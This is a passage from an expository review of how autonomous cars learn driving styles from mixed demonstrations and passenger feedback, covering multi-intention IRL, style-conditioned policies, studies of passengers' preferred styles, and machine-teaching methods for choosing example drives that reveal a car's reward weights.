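The demonstrations so far have all come from one driver, but large traffic datasets contain many drivers, and nobody has labelled their styles. Suppose half the merges come from the calm driver above, who merges behind nine times out of ten, and half from an aggressive driver who merges ahead nine times out of ten. With d fixed at 1, the calm driver has c = 10.4 and the aggressive one has c = 1.6. In the combined data, each manoeuvre occurs half the time, so the program learns c = 6, the flip point from the first section, and the car merges ahead or behind at random. Neither driver behaves like this, and a passenger would struggle to predict what the car will do.

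If the dataset shows who was driving, the program can learn a separate reward function for each person, as Huang, Lv and Wu did. If it doesn't, multi-intention IRL can try to separate the styles. It assumes that the data come from K types of driver, each with its own reward function:

P(ξ) = π₁P₁(ξ) + π₂P₂(ξ) + … + πₖPₖ(ξ)

Here Pₖ is the maximum-entropy model with the reward function of type k, and πₖ is the share of drives that come from that type. The program estimates how likely each drive is to belong to each type. It then relearns each type's reward function from the drives, weighting each drive by its probability of belonging to that type, and repeats both steps.

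For example, a recorded drive might contain four merges, three behind and one ahead. The calm type would produce that sequence with probability 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.073, and the aggressive type with probability 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.0009. If both types are equally common, the driver is about 99% likely to be calm. If the recording contained only one merge, and it was behind, that figure would be only 90%, so longer recordings make the types easier to tell apart.

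In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koev (2026) points out two weaknesses of this approach. When neural networks represent the rewards, the types may result from the sorting procedure rather than reflect recognizable styles. The method also produces several reward functions but doesn't determine which one the car should use.

Koev has the designer choose the style in advance. His system gives each moment of a drive two scores, one for the car's own progress and one for its effect on others. Slowing down for others improves the second score, and forcing them to brake lowers it. An angle α sets the balance:

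target = cos α × own score + sin α × social score

At 0° only the car's own progress counts, and at 90° only its effect on others does. The program learns from all the demonstrations but is penalized when its reward function strays from the target. The car is meant to learn from every driver how to handle traffic, while the designer decides how considerate it should be.

Koev tested this on equal numbers of selfish, considerate and altruistic demonstrations. In a simple grid world with an intersection, the car trained without a target stopped before the crossing and never went through, even when no traffic was coming. It had copied the most yielding style to excess, whereas the car in the merging example had settled on a compromise between the styles. With α at 0°, the car never gave way. At 45°, it stopped for traffic one cell away and sometimes crossed when the traffic was further off.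 At 90°, it behaved exactly as it had without a target and never crossed.

In a more realistic intersection simulator, the car without a target reached its destination in only 23.6% of attempts, crashed in 18.0%, and ran out of time in 58.4%. With the selfish target, it arrived in 55% of attempts and crashed in 29%. With the considerate target, it arrived in 46% and crashed in 23%. These crash rates would be far too high on a real road, but the simulated experts who provided the demonstrations crashed about as often, in 29% of attempts for the selfish expert and 25% for the considerate one. The experiments are therefore evidence that a designer can steer what a car learns from mixed data, but not that the resulting driving is safe. They also used artificial drivers with three clearly distinct styles, and real drivers would be harder to separate.

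### One car with several styles

Koev trains a separate policy for each target, whereas several recent systems train a single policy that takes the desired style as an input, as the self-play systems in the first section do. People who use these systems can easily overlook that, in some of them, the designers write the reward function and label certain settings "conservative" or "aggressive". A passenger in such a car learns the designers' idea of aggression, which may not match any actual driver's.

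*Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its reward function includes rewards for passing checkpoints and reaching the destination, and penalties for collisions and for straying from the middle of the lane. For each practice drive, the program draws a style value that sets the weights of these four terms together, and the policy receives an encoded version of the weights. All styles have the same target speed and penalty for lost time, but they differ in how large the penalties for collisions and lane deviations are relative to the rewards for progress.

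The car practises mostly in a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict how a traffic scene will develop. After 100,000 imagined drives of three seconds each, training continues in CARLA, a driving simulator. There the car tries the same scene six times with the same weights, and the program reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The program compares scores only within a style because different weights produce different ranges of scores. With ordinary reinforcement learning alone, the styles hardly differed, scoring 0.151 on a measure of how varied the trajectories were. Adding the group comparisons raised the score to 0.524.

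Han and colleagues then tested three settings on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. The scores below are for particular driving tasks, and higher is better:

| Style | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Giving way | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 38 | 45 | 80 | 65 | 72 |
| Moderate | 45 | 65 | 80 | 65 | 70 |
| Aggressive | 51 | 75 | 70 | 45 | 65 |

The aggressive car was better at overtaking and worse at giving way. The moderate car braked and gave way as well as the conservative one and differed from it mainly in merging and overtaking, so a passenger who saw only emergency stops could not tell the two apart.

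The researchers also tested the policy on a small, slow automated vehicle in 180 trials with obstacles, pedestrians, oncoming vehicles and turns. In the conservative setting, the vehicle kept an average minimum distance of 1.41 metres from obstacles and other road users, compared with 0.94 metres in the aggressive setting, and it moved more smoothly. Five of the seven collisions happened in the aggressive setting. Sixty trials per style are too few to compare crash rates reliably, but the difference in clearance is large enough for a passenger to notice.

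### Drive My Way

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine a style that designers define with one that the car learns from people. Their system responds to plain-language instructions such as "I'm late for work" and adapts to a driver's long-term habits. It builds on a model that turns camera images and text into driving commands.

For the instructions, the researchers use a reward function with three terms:

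reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

The safety term checks that the car's time to collision stays above a minimum. The efficiency term rewards driving near a preferred speed, and the comfort term checks that steering and acceleration stay within limits. A large language model such as GPT-5 takes the instruction and a description of the scene and proposes the three weights, the preferred speed and the limits. Human experts review the proposals before training. An instruction that calls for aggressive driving leads to a higher preferred speed and more weight on efficiency. The car's interpretation of an instruction such as "I'm late" therefore comes from the language model and the experts rather than from demonstrations.

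To find out whether the weights mattered, Wang and colleagues trained a second version with fixed weights, in which only the limits changed with the style. They tested both on Bench2Drive:

| Version | Instruction | Average speed (m/s) | Comfort score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Aggressive | 7.86 | 15.9 | 71.0% |
| Fixed weights | Conservative | 7.75 | 21.9 | 71.1% |
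| Adapted weights | Aggressive | 7.72 | 21.6 | 67.4% |
| Adapted weights | Conservative | 6.18 | 34.6 | 71.6% |

With fixed weights, the car drove at nearly the same speed whatever the instruction. Adapting the weights made a clear difference, but mostly because the conservative car slowed down. The aggressive car was no faster than before, though it accelerated harder and got a higher efficiency score. These success rates can't be compared with those of *Crisp-Drive*, because Wang and colleagues ended a route as soon as the car hit something.

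The long-term habits do come from people. Thirty drivers filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving, then drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. A neural network learned to turn each questionnaire into a list of numbers that matched the person's recorded driving and differed from other people's. Further training rewarded the car for acting as the driver had. This is learning from demonstrations, but it isn't IRL, because the program never looks for trade-offs that would explain the driving. The list of numbers may capture more of a person's style than a few weights would, but it would probably be harder for a passenger to interpret.

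The researchers trained the system on 25 drivers and kept five for testing. They report results for two drivers from each group. They first sorted drivers with similar habits into clusters and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right one. It did on 11 of 12 test routes for each of the two training drivers, and on 10 of 12 for each of the two test drivers. With an earlier method, which describes each driver by preferences for speed and comfort, it did on only 3 to 7. Ten people also compared the car's driving with the driver's own and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for the earlier method.

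The results for new drivers are surprising because the car worked from their questionnaires, without recordings of their driving. But four drivers is a very small sample, and matching the right cluster only means that the car drives like that kind of person. All the tests took place in a simulator.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the driving style the car has learned. The second driver was much more cautious than the first, and in emergency-braking scenarios with no instruction, the car averaged 8.06 metres per second in the first driver's style and 4.61 in the second's. When told to drive aggressively, it averaged 9.58 in the first style but only 4.97 in the second. The second driver's "aggressive" car was far slower than the first driver's car with no instruction, so someone who borrowed the second car could not tell from the word "aggressive" alone what to expect.

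## Do passengers want the car to drive as they do?

A car that learns from its owner's driving is an improvement only if the owner wants to be driven that way. Most work on demonstrations assumes that owners do. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) still makes this assumption in its system, which adapts a car to recordings of how its user drives.

Basu and colleagues tested this with their 15 students. The students first drove a simulated 9.6-mile route using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. On a later date they rode as passengers through parts of the same route, which the researchers had grouped into four tests. Two were lane changes around a slow car on an expressway, followed by a merge back, and two were turns at intersections.

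Each student rode through every test in four styles, in random order: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own. Nobody knew that their own driving was one of the four. In a pilot, some people had recognized their driving by quirks the simulator caused, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff, so the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and smoothed out the wobble in the steering.

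After each ride, the students rated how much they would like that style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. Basu and colleagues then compared the defensiveness score of each student's favourite style with that of the student's own driving.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .0121). The difference varied by task (p = .0101) and, when each task was tested separately, was significant only for the second lane change and the left turn. In the first lane change, the average preference was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Several of them had left more room than the defensive car did but liked the defensive car best. One student complained that a drive left more room than they would have, not realizing that the drive was their own.

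In each test, between 46% and 67% of the students failed to pick out their own driving style. The defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs had a correlation of only .40 with that of their actual driving, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The style they believed was theirs correlated much more strongly, at .86, with the style they preferred. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

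Causation could also run the other way. Someone who enjoys a ride may assume they drive like that themselves, since few people think of themselves as bad drivers. The students gave both ratings after the same ride, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The experiment was also small, with 15 participants, all of them students and none older than 31. The simulator didn't move, so they never felt the car brake. They could choose only among four styles, which may not have included the one they would have liked most, and the researchers measured all four on a single scale from defensive to aggressive. The main result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis counts each student's choices in the four tests as separate data points. Nine of the students preferred a different style from their own in at least one test, but the other six apparently never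 did.

### A copy of the wrong style

If Basu and colleagues are right, a car can learn the wrong style from demonstrations even when the learning works perfectly. Suppose someone drives with c = 4 in the merging example, and so merges ahead, but wants the car to drive with c = 10. Inverse reinforcement learning would correctly find c = 4. More recordings, even from more varied traffic, would only confirm that value, because the person doesn't act on the preference for c = 10 when driving.

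The results also matter for predicting a car that is said to drive "like you". A passenger who drives with c = 4 but believes their c is closer to 10 will expect the car to merge behind, while a faithful copy will merge ahead. This passenger would better predict a car with c = 10, even though it would be a worse copy of their driving.

Evidence from real roads also suggests that people describe their own driving poorly. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, had 62 people fill in a questionnaire about their driving style and then drive an instrumented car, mainly on rural roads. The answers correlated only modestly with measurements such as acceleration and jerk. Self-descriptions therefore tell us something about how people drive, but they are a weak basis for predicting how a car will drive.

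### Later studies

The closest thing to a replication is *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024). The study used a motion simulator, and 32 people completed it after ten others had dropped out with motion sickness. Participants first steered along a winding rural road, supposedly to get to know it, while the researchers secretly recorded their steering. They were then driven along the same road in four styles: passive, sporty, keeping to the middle of the lane, and a replay of their own steering.

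| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Predictability (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.44 | 3.95 |
| Middle of the lane | 7.92 | 7.87 | 3.89 |
| Own replay | 7.06 | 7.63 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 6.64 | 3.04 |

The passive style scored better than the replay on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. Participants found the passive car more predictable than the replay of their own driving. Only 18% clearly recognized the replay as their own driving, and 23% saw no resemblance.

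The comparison was not quite fair to the replays, though. Half the participants had never used a driving simulator before, so the recordings probably contain clumsy steering as well as personal style, whereas a computer steered smoothly in the other three conditions. The computer also controlled the speed, even while people were steering, so we can conclude little from the results about following distances or braking.

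In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen participants drove on a simulated highway and then rode in an automated car whose driving they could adjust on a screen. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the center of the lane and left longer gaps. Some of these differences may be due to the automation rather than to preference, because participants could adjust settings such as following distance and overtaking but apparently not the position in the lane.

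Shah and colleagues also report that participants often preferred the opposite of their own driving style, which would mean that the fastest drivers wanted the slowest cars. They base this on a similarity measure that was negative for most participants. But depending on how the researchers scaled the data, the measure could also be negative if everyone wanted the car to be more cautious than they were by about the same amount. The safer conclusion is that participants generally wanted a car that drove more cautiously than they did.

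Drivers seem to want even a simple assistance system to leave more space than they do. In *From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025), people chose one of three gaps for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front. They generally chose a longer gap than they kept when driving themselves, but how much longer depended on their driving style and personality. They felt less safe when the gap didn't match their preference.

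Haselberger and colleagues list four earlier studies that found the opposite, that people preferred their own style, and two in which the preference depended on age. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) also call the evidence inconclusive in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. A person's own style can matter even if they don't want the car to copy it. Chen, Huang and Zhang surveyed 204 people for *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust* and found that the effect of a car's style on trust depended on whether the respondent was a careful or an aggressive driver.

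On balance, a self-driving car should drive somewhat more cautiously than its owner when the owner's preference is unknown, but this will be wrong for some people and in some situations. Evidence from ordinary traffic is scarce, as only two of the 20 earlier studies that Haselberger and colleagues compare took place on real highways with normal traffic. One of those two suggests that people prefer more cautious driving because the same movements feel more demanding when the car is in control. If so, people may accept a livelier style once they are used to being driven, but none of these studies lasted long enough to show whether they do.

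### Driving like everyone else

A car could also copy the drivers around it. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, propose adding a penalty to the car's reward function for behaving differently from nearby traffic:

reward = usual reward − β × Σ (difference from the group's average / variance within the group)

The sum runs over features such as speed and direction, and over groups such as all the cars in the same lane. β sets how much conformity counts. Dividing by the variance makes the car conform only where the others agree. Suppose nearby cars are 5 mph faster on average. If their speeds have a variance of 1, the penalty is 5β, but if the variance is 25, the penalty is only 0.2β and the car mostly ignores them.

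Landolfi and Dragan showed people videos of the conforming car and an ordinary one in four situations. The conforming car swerved around a stalled vehicle it couldn't detect, because everyone ahead had swerved. It moved over for an ambulance and exceeded the speed limit along with the other traffic. It also followed three cars off the highway at the wrong exit. The ordinary car crashed into the stalled vehicle, didn't make way for the ambulance, kept to the speed limit and stayed on the highway.

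People preferred the conforming car overall. Since the crash could explain this preference, the researchers ran a second survey without the stalled vehicle, and 83% still said they would rather ride in it. Participants called the conforming car "predictable" and "considerate". They also rated it safer in the speeding scenario, where it was the less cautious car by the usual measures.

The test statistics imply that each survey had only about 12 participants, who watched the cars rather than riding in them. Making way for an ambulance is more a matter of driving correctly than of style, so only the speeding scenario really bears on whether people want their car to drive like everyone else's. Still, a car that drove like those around it would give passengers another way to anticipate it. They could watch the surrounding traffic without knowing the car's weights, though this would fail when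 the other cars were all doing different things.

### Learning from people who are being driven

If people want to be driven differently from how they drive, the car needs their feedback while it is driving. In *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers' preferred driving styles* (Kalabić, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019), passengers in a moving simulator labeled the driving as comfortable or uncomfortable. Each label changed how hard the car was allowed to accelerate, brake and corner. The method settled on a preferred style for each passenger, but only three passengers took part.

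Schwager and colleagues instead learn from corrections. Their system controls the car's speed while the driver supervises and can press either pedal. It remembers where the driver intervened and, on the next trip, aims for the average of its own speed and the driver's there. If it takes a bend at 60 km/h and the driver speeds up to 80, it will aim for 70 next time. If the driver again speeds up to 80, it will then aim for 75. It averages because people tend to overcorrect, and it starts the change earlier than the driver did because people react late.

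Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried an ordinary system and the adaptive one in a simulator. They spent 55% of the driving time correcting the ordinary system and 23% correcting the adaptive one, and average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so part of the improvement could come from practice. Several participants preferred the speeds the adaptive system had learned but were less satisfied overall, because the car sometimes drove faster or slower than the displayed speed without explaining why, so they couldn't predict what it would do.

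This method needs someone at the pedals, which a robotaxi passenger is not. But a passenger can compare two drives through the same scene and say which they would rather have been in. The maximum-entropy model from the previous section already covers this case. With only two trajectories to choose from, A and B, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two drives score the same, the passenger is equally likely to pick either. If drive A scores 2 points more, they pick it 88% of the time. The program then fits the weights to the passenger's choices the same way it fits them to recorded drives.

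Suppose c is equally likely to be 4, 10 or 16, and the weight on delay is again fixed at −1. In the first comparison, merging behind adds a delay of 4 seconds, and the passenger prefers it to merging ahead. In the second, merging behind adds 8 seconds, and the passenger prefers merging ahead.

| Candidate | At the start | After the first choice | After the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4 | 33% | 13% | 20% |
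| c = 10 | 33% | 41% | 59% |
| c = 16 | 33% | 46% | 20% |

Two answers are already evidence for the middle value, without the passenger having to demonstrate a merge. But each answer only shows which of two drives the passenger preferred, while a recording of someone's driving shows exactly how large a gap they left and how hard they braked. Basu and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that a car starts from the person's own driving and learns how their preference differs from it.

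Comparing many pairs of drives takes patience. *From Words to Wheels* (2024) tested a finished system by having ten licensed drivers each judge 100 pairs of clips. For each pair, they chose the clip that better matched a command, such as a request for a smooth ride, or called the two even. Learning several reward weights for one passenger could also take many pairs. Real traffic never repeats exactly, so the pairs would have to come from a simulator or from video, and a passenger watching a video can't feel the braking.

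The program also has to ask which drive the passenger would rather be in, not which is more like their own, because Basu and colleagues found that people can be mistaken about how they drive. People may be able to answer the first question even when they can't describe the difference between the drives. In Haselberger and colleagues' simulator, only 15% of participants clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to oncoming trucks. Yet participants felt less relaxed when a truck approached under every style except the passive one, which moved over the most.

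However, a passenger's choice doesn't show why they made it. In *STAGE*, changing the style setting sometimes changed both the car's speed and the lane it turned into. A passenger who prefers the slower of two such turns may have liked the speed or the lane. To determine which, the program would need another pair of turns that differ only in speed or only in lane.

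## How can a car choose example drives that reveal its priorities?

Passengers can work out a car's weights by watching it drive, but in ordinary traffic this takes time, because many drives would look the same whatever the weights were. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a training phase in which the car shows new passengers a few drives that reveal a lot about its reward function.

In machine teaching, a teacher chooses examples so that a given learner reaches the right conclusion from only a few. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) illustrate the benefit in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* with a learner who has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1. Each example is a number labelled with its side of the threshold. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to get within 0.001 of the answer. A learner who can choose which numbers to ask about needs around 10, since each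 answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs just two examples, one slightly below it and one slightly above, however precise the answer has to be.

A car can teach the weight c in the merging example in the same way. A car with c = 4 merges behind in a scene whose flip point is 3.9 and ahead in one whose flip point is 4.1. A perfect observer who saw both merges would know that c is between 3.9 and 4.1.

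The car could accurately tell a passenger that c = 4, but few passengers could do anything with the number, so the car teaches by example instead. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the need for examples with a geologist who knows how to classify rocks but can't put that knowledge directly into a student's head, and so looks for good rocks to show.

### How an observer's belief changes

Huang and colleagues model the passenger as an observer who gives each candidate set of weights θ a probability. The observer updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

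P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

P(θ) is the observer's belief before seeing any drives, and ξ₁ to ξₙ are the drives. P(ξ | θ) is how likely the observer thinks drive ξ would be if the car had weights θ. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by the total to make the beliefs add up to 1.

The car chooses the scenes whose drives maximize P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ), where θ* is the car's true weights. This requires predicting how the observer will react to each drive, so the method depends heavily on the choice of P(ξ | θ).

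The car chooses only which scenes to show, and in each one it drives as it always would, taking the trajectory that scores best under θ*. People, by contrast, change their actions when they teach, as Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus Doing*. Their participants moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others knew that a partner would have to learn its location from their moves. For two of the goals, participants who were teaching took the path that best distinguished their goal from the others in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were not.

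In another experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and others deducted points. People who were teaching made detours across the safe colours and even looped between them to show that these were safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from these demonstrations than from efficient ones.

A car could exaggerate too, for example by leaving an enormous gap to show that it is cautious. But an observer who assumes that every drive is the car's best would overestimate its caution. The car can avoid this problem by choosing scenes and driving normally in them.

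### An observer who makes no mistakes

The simplest model is an exact observer, who can tell whether a drive is the best one possible under any candidate weights. P(ξ | θ) is 1 if ξ is the best drive under θ, or tied for best, and 0 otherwise. Each drive eliminates the candidates under which another drive would have been better. If all candidates start out equally likely, those that remain are still equally likely.

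Suppose the weight on delay is −1 and the observer thinks that c is 2, 4, 8 or 12, each with probability 1/4. The true value is 4. The car can choose from four scenes, including a new one with a tight gap. In that scene, merging ahead has a closeness of 0.9 and a delay of 1 second, and merging behind has a closeness of 0.1 and a delay of 3.4 seconds.

| Scene | Flip point | What the car does | Candidates eliminated | Belief in c = 4 afterwards |
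|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lane | None | Takes the quickest route | None | 1/4 |
| Heavier traffic | 14 | Merges ahead | None | 1/4 |
| Original scene | 6 | Merges ahead | 8 and 12 | 1/2 |
| Tight gap | 3 | Merges behind | 2 | 1/3 |

The original scene is the best one to show first. Cars with c = 8 or 12 would have merged behind, so only 2 and 4 remain. The tight-gap scene then rules out 2, because a car with c = 2 would have merged ahead. Belief in the true value, c = 4, rises from 1/4 to 1/2 after the first scene and to 1 after the second.

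This observer learns nothing from the heavier traffic, even though the car has to deal with another vehicle, because all four candidates would have the car merge ahead. A scene is informative only if different candidates would lead to different actions.

### Choosing the drives one at a time

Trying every combination is easy with four scenes, but Huang and colleagues had 21,216. Each scene had a three-lane highway and one other car, whose lane, position and speed varied. In some scenes the self-driving car had to merge to the right, and in others it had to continue with the other car ahead or close behind. In most scenes, it could reach its goal without interacting with the other car.

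There are more than 10³⁶ ways to choose ten of these scenes, so Huang and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. At each step, it adds the scene that most raises belief in the true weights, given the scenes already chosen. It stops after ten scenes, or earlier if no further scene helps.

A greedy algorithm can miss the best combination. Suppose there are six wrong candidates, A to F. One scene eliminates A, B, C and D, a second eliminates A, B and E, and a third eliminates C, D and F. The greedy algorithm starts with the first scene because it eliminates the most candidates, and then needs the other two as well, although those two alone would have eliminated all six. This can't happen when c is the only unknown, because the two scenes with flip points closest to the true value, one on either side, together eliminate every candidate that any scene could.

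For an observer who eliminates candidates, though, the greedy algorithm eliminates at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many wrong candidates as the best set of drives of the same size. A drive eliminates the same candidates whenever the car shows it, so showing it later can't eliminate more new ones than showing it earlier. The bound follows from this property of diminishing returns, called submodularity. The guarantee requires all candidates to start out equally likely, and this argument does not extend to observers who lower their belief in a candidate without eliminating it.

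Huang and colleagues state the result in terms of belief, but it applies to the number of candidates eliminated. Belief can have increasing returns, because the tight gap raises it by 1/12 if the car shows that scene first and by 1/2 if the car shows it after the original scene. The difference matters when there are many candidates. If the best set of drives eliminated all 999 wrong candidates out of 1,000, the greedy algorithm could fail to eliminate about 370 of them and still meet the guarantee, and belief in the true weights would be less than 0.3%. Greedy algorithms usually do much better in practice.

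### Teaching without a list of candidates

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, had already worked out how to teach an exact observer who considers every possible set of weights. Each choice that the teacher makes puts a constraint on the weights:

θ · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

The chosen trajectory must score at least as well as the rejected one. Each such constraint splits the space of possible weights with a flat boundary through the origin and rules out one side.

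In the merging example, let d again be the size of the weight on delay, and suppose the observer knows neither c nor d. Merging ahead in the original scene shows that c is at most 6d, and merging behind at the tight gap shows that c is at least 3d. The weights consistent with both choices form a wedge in which c is between 3d and 6d.

Cakmak and Lopes measure the observer's uncertainty as the volume of the remaining region. They estimate this volume by drawing random weights from a box and counting how many satisfy all the constraints. They then greedily pick the demonstration that shrinks the volume most. On a map with two routes to a goal, their algorithm starts the demonstration where the routes score almost the same. The teacher's choice there reveals how it weighs distance against terrain, whereas from a start much nearer to one route, it would make the same choice under many different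 weights.

When demonstrations started from random points, their learner needed about 16 times as many to do as well on that map, and about eight times as many on a map with two goals. They also asked people to teach the tasks. Explaining the idea behind the algorithm to these participants led them to choose more informative examples.

No drive can reveal the overall scale of the weights. A car with c = 4 and d = 1 makes the same choices as one with c = 8 and d = 2, because doubling both weights doubles every score. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) therefore aim to teach only what affects behaviour. All the weights under which the teacher's behaviour is optimal form what they call a behavioural equivalence class. A learner who infers any weights in this class can do as well as the teacher, except in degenerate cases such as when every weight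 is zero.

Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

1. It computes the best behaviour under the true weights and lists the constraints that this behaviour implies.
2. It removes every constraint that already follows from the others.
3. For each possible demonstration, it works out which of the remaining constraints a learner could infer.
4. It picks the demonstration that adds the most new constraints, and repeats this until it has covered them all.

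In the merging example, the original scene shows that c ≤ 6d, the tight gap shows that c ≥ 3d, the heavier traffic shows that c ≤ 14d, and the empty lane shows that d ≥ 0. The first two constraints imply the other two, so the algorithm drops the heavier traffic and the empty lane. It then needs only two drives, one for each remaining constraint. If the car will face only these four scenes, there is nothing left to teach, because any c between 3d and 6d produces the same driving.

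Finding the fewest demonstrations that cover every constraint is a set-cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate with a greedy algorithm. Brown and Niekum give their algorithm the same 1 − 1/e guarantee. Strictly, that guarantee applies to covering as many constraints as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. The standard guarantee for covering all of them is weaker. The greedy algorithm may need more demonstrations than the best solution, by a factor that grows slowly with the number of constraints.

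SCOT also avoids a flaw in measuring volume. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the constraints force their scores to be equal. The remaining region is then flat and has no volume, so the older method measures no remaining uncertainty, even though with five weights the region could still contain a four-dimensional range of possibilities.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grid worlds with eight features. Even with ten million random samples, the volume method stopped after an average of 8.5 examples, and the learner chose wrong actions in about 19% of states. This method took almost three hours per world. SCOT took about a second and chose 17 examples, and the learner then chose wrong actions in 0.7% of states.

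### Why the scenes have to vary

Showing the original scene again would teach an exact observer nothing new. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave several reward functions possible. Their algorithm extends SCOT by first choosing environments that reveal different constraints and then choosing the feedback to give in each. Learners taught this way did better in new environments than learners given the same amount of feedback spread uniformly.

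Larian and colleagues also compared types of feedback. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each demonstration implies that the teacher rejected many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between two trajectories narrowed the weights down further, because comparisons can also rank trajectories that the teacher would never demonstrate.

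Their learners are algorithms, which can compute the rejected alternatives without being shown them. A passenger who watches a car merge ahead may not realize that merging behind was possible, or how long it would have taken. The car might therefore teach people more by showing the rejected drive next to the one it chose.

### Why people are not exact observers

If cars can choose from more than two trajectories, one with c = 4 and one with c = 4.1 might both merge ahead but leave slightly different gaps. An exact observer would notice the difference and could identify the weights from a single drive. When Huang and colleagues ran their algorithm for an exact observer, it selected only one example.

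One merge is unlikely to teach a person so much, because a passenger gets only a rough impression of it. Huang and colleagues also point out that people can't reliably tell the best trajectory from one that is only slightly worse. SCOT has the same problem. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that its few examples lie at the boundaries between decisions, which suits a learner who relies only on IRL and misses no detail. A person might not notice what makes such an example informative.

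### Observers who make mistakes

Huang and colleagues replace the exact observer with several approximate ones. An approximate observer compares the drive they saw with the drive each candidate reward function would have produced, and tolerates some difference between the two. These observers vary in how they measure the difference and how they respond to it.

| What the observer compares | Elimination | Gradual reweighting |
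|---|---|---|
| Reward: how many points worse the observed drive is than the candidate's best drive, scored with the candidate's weights | Rule out the candidate if the difference is above τ | Multiply belief by exp(−λ × difference) |
| Path: the average distance between the two trajectories over time | Rule out the candidate if the distance is above τ | Multiply belief by exp(−λ × distance) |
| Strategy: whether the two drives are of the same type, such as merging ahead | Rule out the candidate if the strategies differ | Same as elimination |

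τ (tau) is the largest difference that the observer overlooks, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly differences count. The two columns give the same model for strategy because Huang and colleagues set the distance to zero within a strategy and to infinity between strategies, which leaves five distinct models. The exact observer is elimination by reward with τ = 0.

Suppose a car with c = 2 would also merge ahead in the original scene, but on a path averaging 3 metres from that of the car with c = 4. An observer who compares strategies can't tell the two cars apart. One who compares paths rules out c = 2 if τ is 1 metre but keeps it if τ is 5 metres. An observer who compares rewards keeps c = 2 if, under that car's reward function, the wider path would earn almost as much as its own, even if the two merges look quite different.

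The models also represent different human weaknesses. Comparing by reward describes people who find it hard to judge how well a drive serves a given set of priorities. Comparing by path describes people who confuse drives that look alike. Comparing by strategy is a coarser version of comparing by path, for people who remember that the car merged ahead but not how closely.

With only the two trajectories per scene, a gradual, reward-based observer with λ = 1 learns as follows:

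| Candidate | Belief at the start | Points lost by merging ahead in the original scene | Belief afterwards | Points lost by merging behind at the tight gap | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 25% | 0 | 41% | 0.8 | 24% |
| c = 4 | 25% | 0 | 41% | 0 | 54% |
| c = 8 | 25% | 1 | 15% | 0 | 20% |
| c = 12 | 25% | 3 | 2% | 0 | 3% |

Under c = 8, for example, merging ahead in the original scene scores −5.8 and merging behind scores −4.8. The observer saw the car merge ahead, which is one point worse than the best drive, so they multiply their belief in c = 8 by exp(−1), or about 0.37. After both drives, this observer's belief in the true value is about 0.54, whereas the exact observer is certain.

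Repeating drives helps the gradual observer but not the exact one. If the car shows both merges again, the gradual observer's belief in c = 4 rises to about 75%. This observer also learns more when the two merges differ more in score. If merging ahead had a closeness of 0.9 in the original scene and merging behind took 5.8 seconds, the flip point would still be 6. But for a car with c = 8, merging ahead would now score 1.6 points lower than merging behind, so the observer would multiply their belief in c = 8 by 0.20 instead of 0.37.

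An observer who eliminates candidates by reward with τ = 2 learns less from the same two drives. The original scene rules out only c = 12, since c = 8 loses only one point there, and the tight gap rules out nothing. That leaves c = 2, 4 and 8, each with probability 1/3.

### The link to the maximum-entropy model

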